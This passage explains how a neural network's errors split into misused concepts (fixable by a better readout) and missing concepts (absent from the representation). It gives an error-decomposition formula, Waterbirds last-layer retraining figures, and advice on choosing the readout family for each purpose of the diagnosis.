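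Experiments can vary how well a concept fits a representation. *Lexical Consensus* (2026) teaches artificial agents new words without changing how they represent images. Some words match a single visual category, and others combine two categories at varying distances in the representation. The experiment tests whether agents succeed when the members of a concept resemble one another and fail when they don't. A failure on a word for two distant categories would mean that the representation makes the combination hard to learn, not that the agents can't distinguish the images.

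There is also no single test for whether a network has a concept. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2022) proposes separate tests for several criteria from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's theory of concepts. If a network passes some of these tests and fails others, a yes-or-no answer leaves out useful information.

But it doesn't follow that misused and missing concepts lie on a single scale. Let E be a model's error rate, E_F the lowest error rate that any readout in a chosen family F could achieve from its representation, and E_min the lowest that any system could achieve from the original input. Then

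E = (E − E_F) + (E_F − E_min) + E_min

The first term is the error due to misuse, because a better readout would remove it. The second is the error due to what the representation lacks. Both can take any value from zero upward, and a model can have a lot of one and little of the other. Improving the readout reduces only the first. Improving the representation can reduce the total further, but only if the readout uses the improvement.

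The Waterbirds experiments give rough estimates of how much error comes from misused concepts. A network pretrained on other photographs misclassified 25.1 percent of pictures in its worst group. Replacing its last layer removed 18 percentage points of that error, or about 72 percent of it, so the failure was mostly misuse. A network without pretraining misclassified 93.1 percent, and replacing its last layer removed 47 points, or about half, so its failure was a more even mixture of misused and missing concepts. These figures probably understate misuse, because a last layer fitted to more pictures might have removed more of the error.

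The split also changes with F, since readouts that can use CLIP's separate patches tell left from right far better than those limited to its summary vector. A developer should therefore choose F to suit the purpose of the diagnosis before making it. To decide whether retraining the last layer will work, F should contain only last layers that the available data can train. To decide whether a monitor can read the concept, F should contain the probes the monitor could use. To predict whether a little fine-tuning could make a model start using a concept, F should contain the readouts such fine-tuning could produce. The same failure may count as a missing concept for the first purpose and a misused one for the third.
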